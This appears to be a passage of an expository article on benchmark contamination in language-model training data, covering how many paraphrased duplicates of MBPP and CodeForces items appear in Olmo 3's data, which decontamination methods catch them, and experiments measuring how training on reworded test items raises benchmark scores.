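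Most of what the search found for MBPP is probably ordinary code rather than leaked test items, and few developers would want to delete so much of it. The matches still affect how to interpret the score, because a model that has trained on many versions of nearly every exercise is not solving unseen problems, however the versions got there. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may reasonably want to include all common tasks in the training data, but argue that they should then state that the test no longer measures performance on new kinds of problem.

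The objection is much weaker for CodeForces. Contest organisers try to set original problems, and a training example that repeats a quantity invented for one of them, with all the same numerical limits, is not ordinary programming text.

### The estimate of four duplicates in 10,000

Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of a given test item, and they use this rate to decide how many duplicates to include in a training experiment. The calculation uses the random selections for MBPP. If 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts are duplicates, and there are none further down, the overall rate is

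0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004.

At this rate, 350 million texts would contain 140,000 duplicates per MBPP exercise. However, an appendix gives a figure of between "tens" and one hundred across the whole dataset. That figure presumably counts only duplicates among the texts that the judge read, so it would greatly underestimate the total.

The larger figure also seems wrong. A rate of 4 in 10,000 for each of the 257 exercises would mean that about 10% of the texts duplicated some MBPP exercise, unless many texts matched several. A share that high is hard to believe for a corpus made up mostly of web pages.

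One possible explanation is that the 40% is an average over datasets of very different sizes. The table shows what that rate would mean for each dataset if it applied equally to all.

| Dataset | Approximate number of texts | Most similar 0.1% | Implied duplicates per MBPP exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining sample | 350 million | 350,000 | 140,000 |
| Instruction examples | 2 million | 2,000 | 800 |
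| Preference pairs | 260,000 | 260 | 104 |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 169,000 | 169 | 68 |

The judge assessed 100 candidates per exercise from each dataset, so a simple average would give the reinforcement learning prompts as much weight as the main pretraining sample, which is about 2,000 times as large. A rate of 4 in 10,000 is believable for instruction data, which contains many short programming exercises, but much less so for pretraining text.

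The estimate also applies only to MBPP. The average CodeForces problem had a few confirmed duplicates among the same 350 million texts, and MuSR had none, so the natural rate of contamination differs between benchmarks.

### What other methods would have removed

Spiesberger and colleagues also ran other detection methods on the pairs they had confirmed. They reproduced several developers' published procedures and added some standard alternatives. The table gives the percentage of confirmed pairs that each method would have removed.

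| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character strings (GPT-4) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13-grams (GPT-3) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash and shared 13-grams | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Code-clone detection | – | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | – | 0.20 |
| All methods together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The researchers did not run the last two individual methods on CodeForces because its problems are mostly prose. The string methods do better on CodeForces than on MBPP, probably because contest problems are long and some rewordings keep whole phrases, such as the sentence that limits input size.

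These percentages don't compare string matching and embeddings fairly, because the test includes only pairs that an embedding search had already found. A long text that quotes a benchmark question in the middle could share a 50-character string with the benchmark and still have a distant embedding, so the test would leave it out. Ai2 had also removed some n-gram matches before releasing the data, which left fewer easy cases for the string methods to find.

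A fairer comparison would run both searches on the same corpus and use each to check the other. Suppose a string search found 50 real duplicates and the embedding search found 40 of them. If the two methods missed duplicates independently, the embedding search's detection recall would be about 80%. Independence is doubtful, because string searches mostly find lightly edited copies, which embeddings also find easily. The result would still be a useful upper estimate, and it would not depend on planted duplicates.

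Still, all the methods together left 89% of the CodeForces pairs and more than 99% of the MBPP pairs in place.

UniXcoder, an embedding model for code from 2022, recovered only one in 500 of the MBPP pairs that the newer and much larger encoder had found. This is partly because the threshold was fixed at 0.8, and a pair can rank highly without reaching it. The older encoder may also be worse at matching an exercise written in English with a program. Reusing the code-clone detector DB-SSCD would probably find few of these duplicates, however well its index worked, because it has an even older encoder and usually a stricter threshold.

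### What developers check before release

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the decontamination methods disclosed for nine models or model families, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. All the methods the developers named compare strings, and those that use n-grams use lengths of 10 to 20 tokens. Google mentioned a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but did not describe it.

Some newer reports use embeddings, but not necessarily on the pretraining data. *IronLLM* describes a 654-million-parameter model from Xpeng, a Chinese maker of cars and robots. Xpeng checked the model's 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data with 5-grams, using a score weighted like decon's. It counted an item as contaminated if the score was at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone was at least 0.5, and settled borderline cases by hand.

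Xpeng used embeddings only for the fine-tuning data, which consists of several million conversations. That is a sensible place to start, because many reworded contest problems were found in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, but Xpeng did not check the pretraining data for paraphrases.

To estimate the effect of contamination, Xpeng removed the flagged items from eight benchmarks and scored the model again. The changes ranged from a fall of 1.7 percentage points on GSM8K to a rise of 2.3 on MBPP. Xpeng concludes that contamination had a limited impact, but does not give the number of items it flagged.

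The scores do set a minimum. Let A be the original score, C the score on the unflagged items, a the score on the flagged items and f the share flagged. Then

A = (1 − f) × C + f × a, so f = (C − A) / (C − a).

The GSM8K score fell from 78.6 to 76.9 when the flagged questions were removed. Even if the model had answered every flagged question correctly, they would make up 1.7 / 23.1, or about 7%, of the benchmark. Any lower accuracy on them implies a larger share. The MBPP score rose from 45.0 to 47.3, so even if the model had failed every flagged problem, they would make up about 5%. Xpeng must therefore have found possible contamination in a noticeable part of both benchmarks.

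The rise on MBPP means the model did worse on the flagged exercises than on the rest. Flagged and unflagged items can differ in difficulty, so contamination may have helped the model even if the score changes little. The comparison also misses any paraphrases in the pretraining data, so the test items they match remain in the supposedly clean set, and it assumes that a duplicate helps only with the item it duplicates.

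## Whether training on paraphrased items raises scores

A duplicate matters to an auditor only if training on it changes the benchmark score. The most direct test is to train the same model with and without duplicates. Riddell and colleagues found an accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar exercises, but the main doubt about it is that the familiar ones may have been easier. Training the model both ways avoids this problem.

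### Fine-tuning on nothing but rewordings

In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two open model families from Meta, on altered versions of whole test sets. They then tested the models on the original questions. The table gives the percentage correct before and after fine-tuning for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Training data | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
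|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions and options reworded | 45.3 | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| MMLU, questions and options in Chinese | 45.3 | 74.3 | 54.8 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K, reworded | 14.6 | 86.7 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval, rewritten in Python | 32.9 | 67.7 | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval, translated into C | 32.9 | 45.7 | 36.0 | 48.2 |

When the researchers reworded the MMLU questions but not the answer options, the 13B model scored 89.9%, presumably because it could also remember the options.

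These gains are best read as an upper bound. The training data contained only rewordings of the test questions, and for MMLU the models trained on it 16 times. In a real corpus, a rewording is one text among billions, and the model may train on it only once. Every test question also had a rewording in the training data, so the experiment can't distinguish remembering particular answers from getting better at that kind of question.

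### Testing on items without duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues separated these two effects by splitting each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any gain reflected a broader skill.

The MuSR duplicates were new stories, and in some of them the researchers had changed clues that did not affect the answer. The MBPP duplicates were new Python solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had also used both sets to compare similarity measures. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced the categories, for example turning colours into shapes.

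The related benchmarks were TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with only one figure for a benchmark where neither half had duplicates.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
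| MuSR | New stories, same clues | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | New stories, one branch of clues changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | New stories, innocent suspect's clues changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar instruction data, no duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
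| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, new categories | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| ZebraLogic | All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar instruction data, no duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | New Python solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar instruction data, no duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

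On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves of the benchmark, whichever kind of duplicate the model trained on. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on the half whose duplicates it hadn't trained on, so the model must have learned something about how to solve MuSR's story problems.

Some of that probably came from the worked reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the training examples. In a shorter run on exact copies, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% with reasoning from Opus but 82.5% with reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model. Opus itself scored 91.6% and GPT-4.1 mini scored 84.0%, so Olmo 3 came fairly close to its teacher in each case.

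Another useful control would be to train on new MuSR stories built from new diagrams, with the same teacher. If scores rose just as much, the gain would come from practising the task, not from duplicates of test items. None of the reported runs included this control.

The effect was much weaker on ZebraLogic. Exact copies helped, but paraphrases and reordered clues made almost no difference, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too unlike the test. In addition, Olmo 3 had already trained on many ZebraLogic test puzzles, so the half without duplicates was not really new to it.

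Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 points on the other. Training on new solutions raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points, but the standard error on each score is about 3.4 points, so chance could explain gains of that size. It also raised HumanEval accuracy by 11.7 points, more than on either half of MBPP. The model may therefore have become better at short Python exercises in general, perhaps because the solutions came from a stronger model.

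Scores on the other two related benchmarks barely changed, but these benchmarks are poor controls. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so it may have been too weak at those stories for any improvement to show. ARC-Challenge's science questions have little to do with logic puzzles. All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning might produce larger or smaller effects.

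If the MuSR result holds for other benchmarks, removing the matched items and rescoring the model, as Xpeng did, would not correct the score, because the model's score on the remaining items would be inflated too.

### Similar passages that are not duplicates

The most important rows in the table for similarity search are those for similar data without duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues took the texts in Olmo 3's training data whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark items, left out the duplicates, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Accuracy changed little on MuSR and MBPP but fell by 14 points on ZebraLogic.

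A high similarity score alone is not evidence of contamination. Apart from copies of its test puzzles, most of the close matches for ZebraLogic were much easier puzzles of the same type. An auditor who flagged everything above a threshold would report these as contamination, even though training on texts like them lowered the model's score on the test.

The evidence that similar text has no effect is weaker. For MuSR, even the closest passages had a similarity of only about 0.4, so the experiment did not test text that was close to the benchmark. For MBPP, the similar texts raised accuracy by 2.4 points and the new solutions raised it by 7.2 on the half without duplicates. This difference is well within the margin of error. The answers may also have differed in quality, since the paper's method section mentions reasoning from Opus only for the duplicates.

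### Duplicates mixed into ordinary fine-tuning data

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. They made four new stories for each of 125 MuSR items and put these 500 duplicates into a set of 10,000 instruction examples. Each item therefore had duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. MuSR has no known natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as contaminated as MBPP.

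They fine-tuned three base models on this mixture, on a clean set with no duplicates, and on a set with four exact copies of each item. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data (epochs). "Seen" items had duplicates or copies in the contaminated sets, and "unseen" items did not.

| Model | Items | Before | Clean | New stories | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
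| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Compared with clean training, the new stories added 10 to 11 points on unseen items in all three models, and only three to six points more than that on seen ones. Exact copies added 23 to 39 points on seen items, but 0 to 12 on unseen ones. The models evidently memorised many of the copied items, whereas most of their gain from the new stories applied to the whole benchmark.

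The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing. After five epochs, the contaminated model was no better than the clean one on unseen items. More than half of the final gap came from the clean model's later drop from 57.4% to 51.0%. With Qwen3.5, the contaminated model already led by 12.6 points after five epochs.

Exposure was also higher than the rate suggests. The model saw each item 40 times (four duplicates over ten epochs), and MuSR stories made up 5% of the training data. The clean set contained none, so this experiment has the same gap as the earlier one. It does not show whether 500 unrelated MuSR stories would have helped just as much.

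### Rewordings in pretraining data

Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the closest pretraining experiment as part of *Hubble*, a set of open models for studying memorisation. They inserted MMLU test questions, reworded by GPT-4.1 mini, into 100 billion tokens of web text, then pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on it. Each question appeared up to 256 times, in a different wording each time.

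Both models scored no better than chance on the original questions. Yang and colleagues got very different results, even though both teams used the same instructions for rewording MMLU.

The most likely explanation is that the models in *Hubble* could not yet do the test. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scored 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while Llama 2 13B scored 54.8% before it was trained on rewordings. The ordinary model scored 53.9% when trained on 500 billion tokens, but Wei and colleagues did not train a version with rewordings on that much text. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that can already answer many of the questions.

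The same models did learn from paraphrased biographies of invented people. Given the rest of a biography and several candidates for a missing fact, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. Given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies for heavily repeated biographies. The paraphrases kept every name, date and place unchanged, which probably made learning from them easier than connecting two wordings of an exam question.

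Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on 0 to 3,162 exact copies of the MATH test set, then tested them on the original problems and on altered versions. With about 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training tokens, the models solved nearly all the original problems. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less. It fell to zero when they kept the wording and changed the numbers, as in the two GSM8K questions about Emil and Diane.

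These models had memorised text without learning any mathematics, and uncontaminated models of the same size also scored about zero. A larger model that could already solve some of the problems might have recognised the reworded ones.

A near-duplicate can even lower a score. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of slightly different sentences with opposite answers. For example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). Wei and colleagues inserted one sentence from each pair into the training data. On the other sentence, the models did worse than on pairs they had never trained on, presumably because they repeated the memorised answer. A search would probably return both sentences as close matches, so the judge's instructions should include a check that the answer is the same.

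No published experiment seems to have included realistic amounts of reworded test items in the pretraining data of a model that is good at the benchmark, so the effect of pretraining on them is unknown.

### How much near-duplicates add to memorisation

One reason rewordings transfer poorly in pretraining may be that models memorise particular words more than meanings. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy of a text helps a model memorise the original. They generated 100-token sequences, inserted each into a book along with nine altered versions, and continued pretraining existing models on those books.

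The study measured memorisation by how well a statistical test could distinguish the inserted sequences from new ones, using the probabilities the model assigned to them. In an earlier version, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), the test's AUC was 0.59 after a single copy and 0.90 after ten exact copies. It was still 0.87 when the altered versions each had four tokens replaced.

The 2026 study expresses such results as a fraction of an exact copy, ρ. To calculate ρ, the researchers find how many exact copies would produce the same AUC and divide that number by the number of altered versions. If ρ is 0.6, ten altered versions add as much as six exact copies. The table gives ρ for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

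| Alteration | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10% replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15% replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| 50% replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random helped the model memorise the original text more than any of the paraphrases did, even though the replacements ruin the meaning. Paraphrases helped more when they shared more four-token runs with the original. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens and at most slightly on meaning.

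String matching and embedding search therefore address somewhat different risks. Lightly edited copies add most to memorisation, and a string search with short n-grams can find many of them. Semantic duplicates add less to memorisation, but a model can learn a method or a type of question from them, as seems to have happened with the MuSR stories.

This study measured memorisation of invented text, not accuracy on a benchmark. Its models had at most 2.7 billion parameters, and the researchers note that larger models trained from scratch might memorise more by meaning.

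### When the model meets the duplicate

The effect of inserted text also depends on when in training the model sees it. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of pretraining, the final model had not memorised it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same text was spread throughout. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment with benchmark questions inserted early in training. After much more training on other text, the effect was still statistically significant for questions repeated 144 times, the highest number tested. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more fresh data weakened the effect of copied MATH problems.

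These experiments used exact copies, but the effect of paraphrases would probably fade in the same way. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore start with the midtraining and fine-tuning data, which are also much smaller and take less compute to embed.

A developer could measure the effect of paraphrases on its own model directly. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers insert some test items at known rates, use them to estimate how much contamination raises accuracy, and subtract that gain from the score. The paper tests the idea in simulations with the *Hubble* models. Inserting reworded items as well would show how much each paraphrase raises the score at full scale, which none of the experiments so far has measured.
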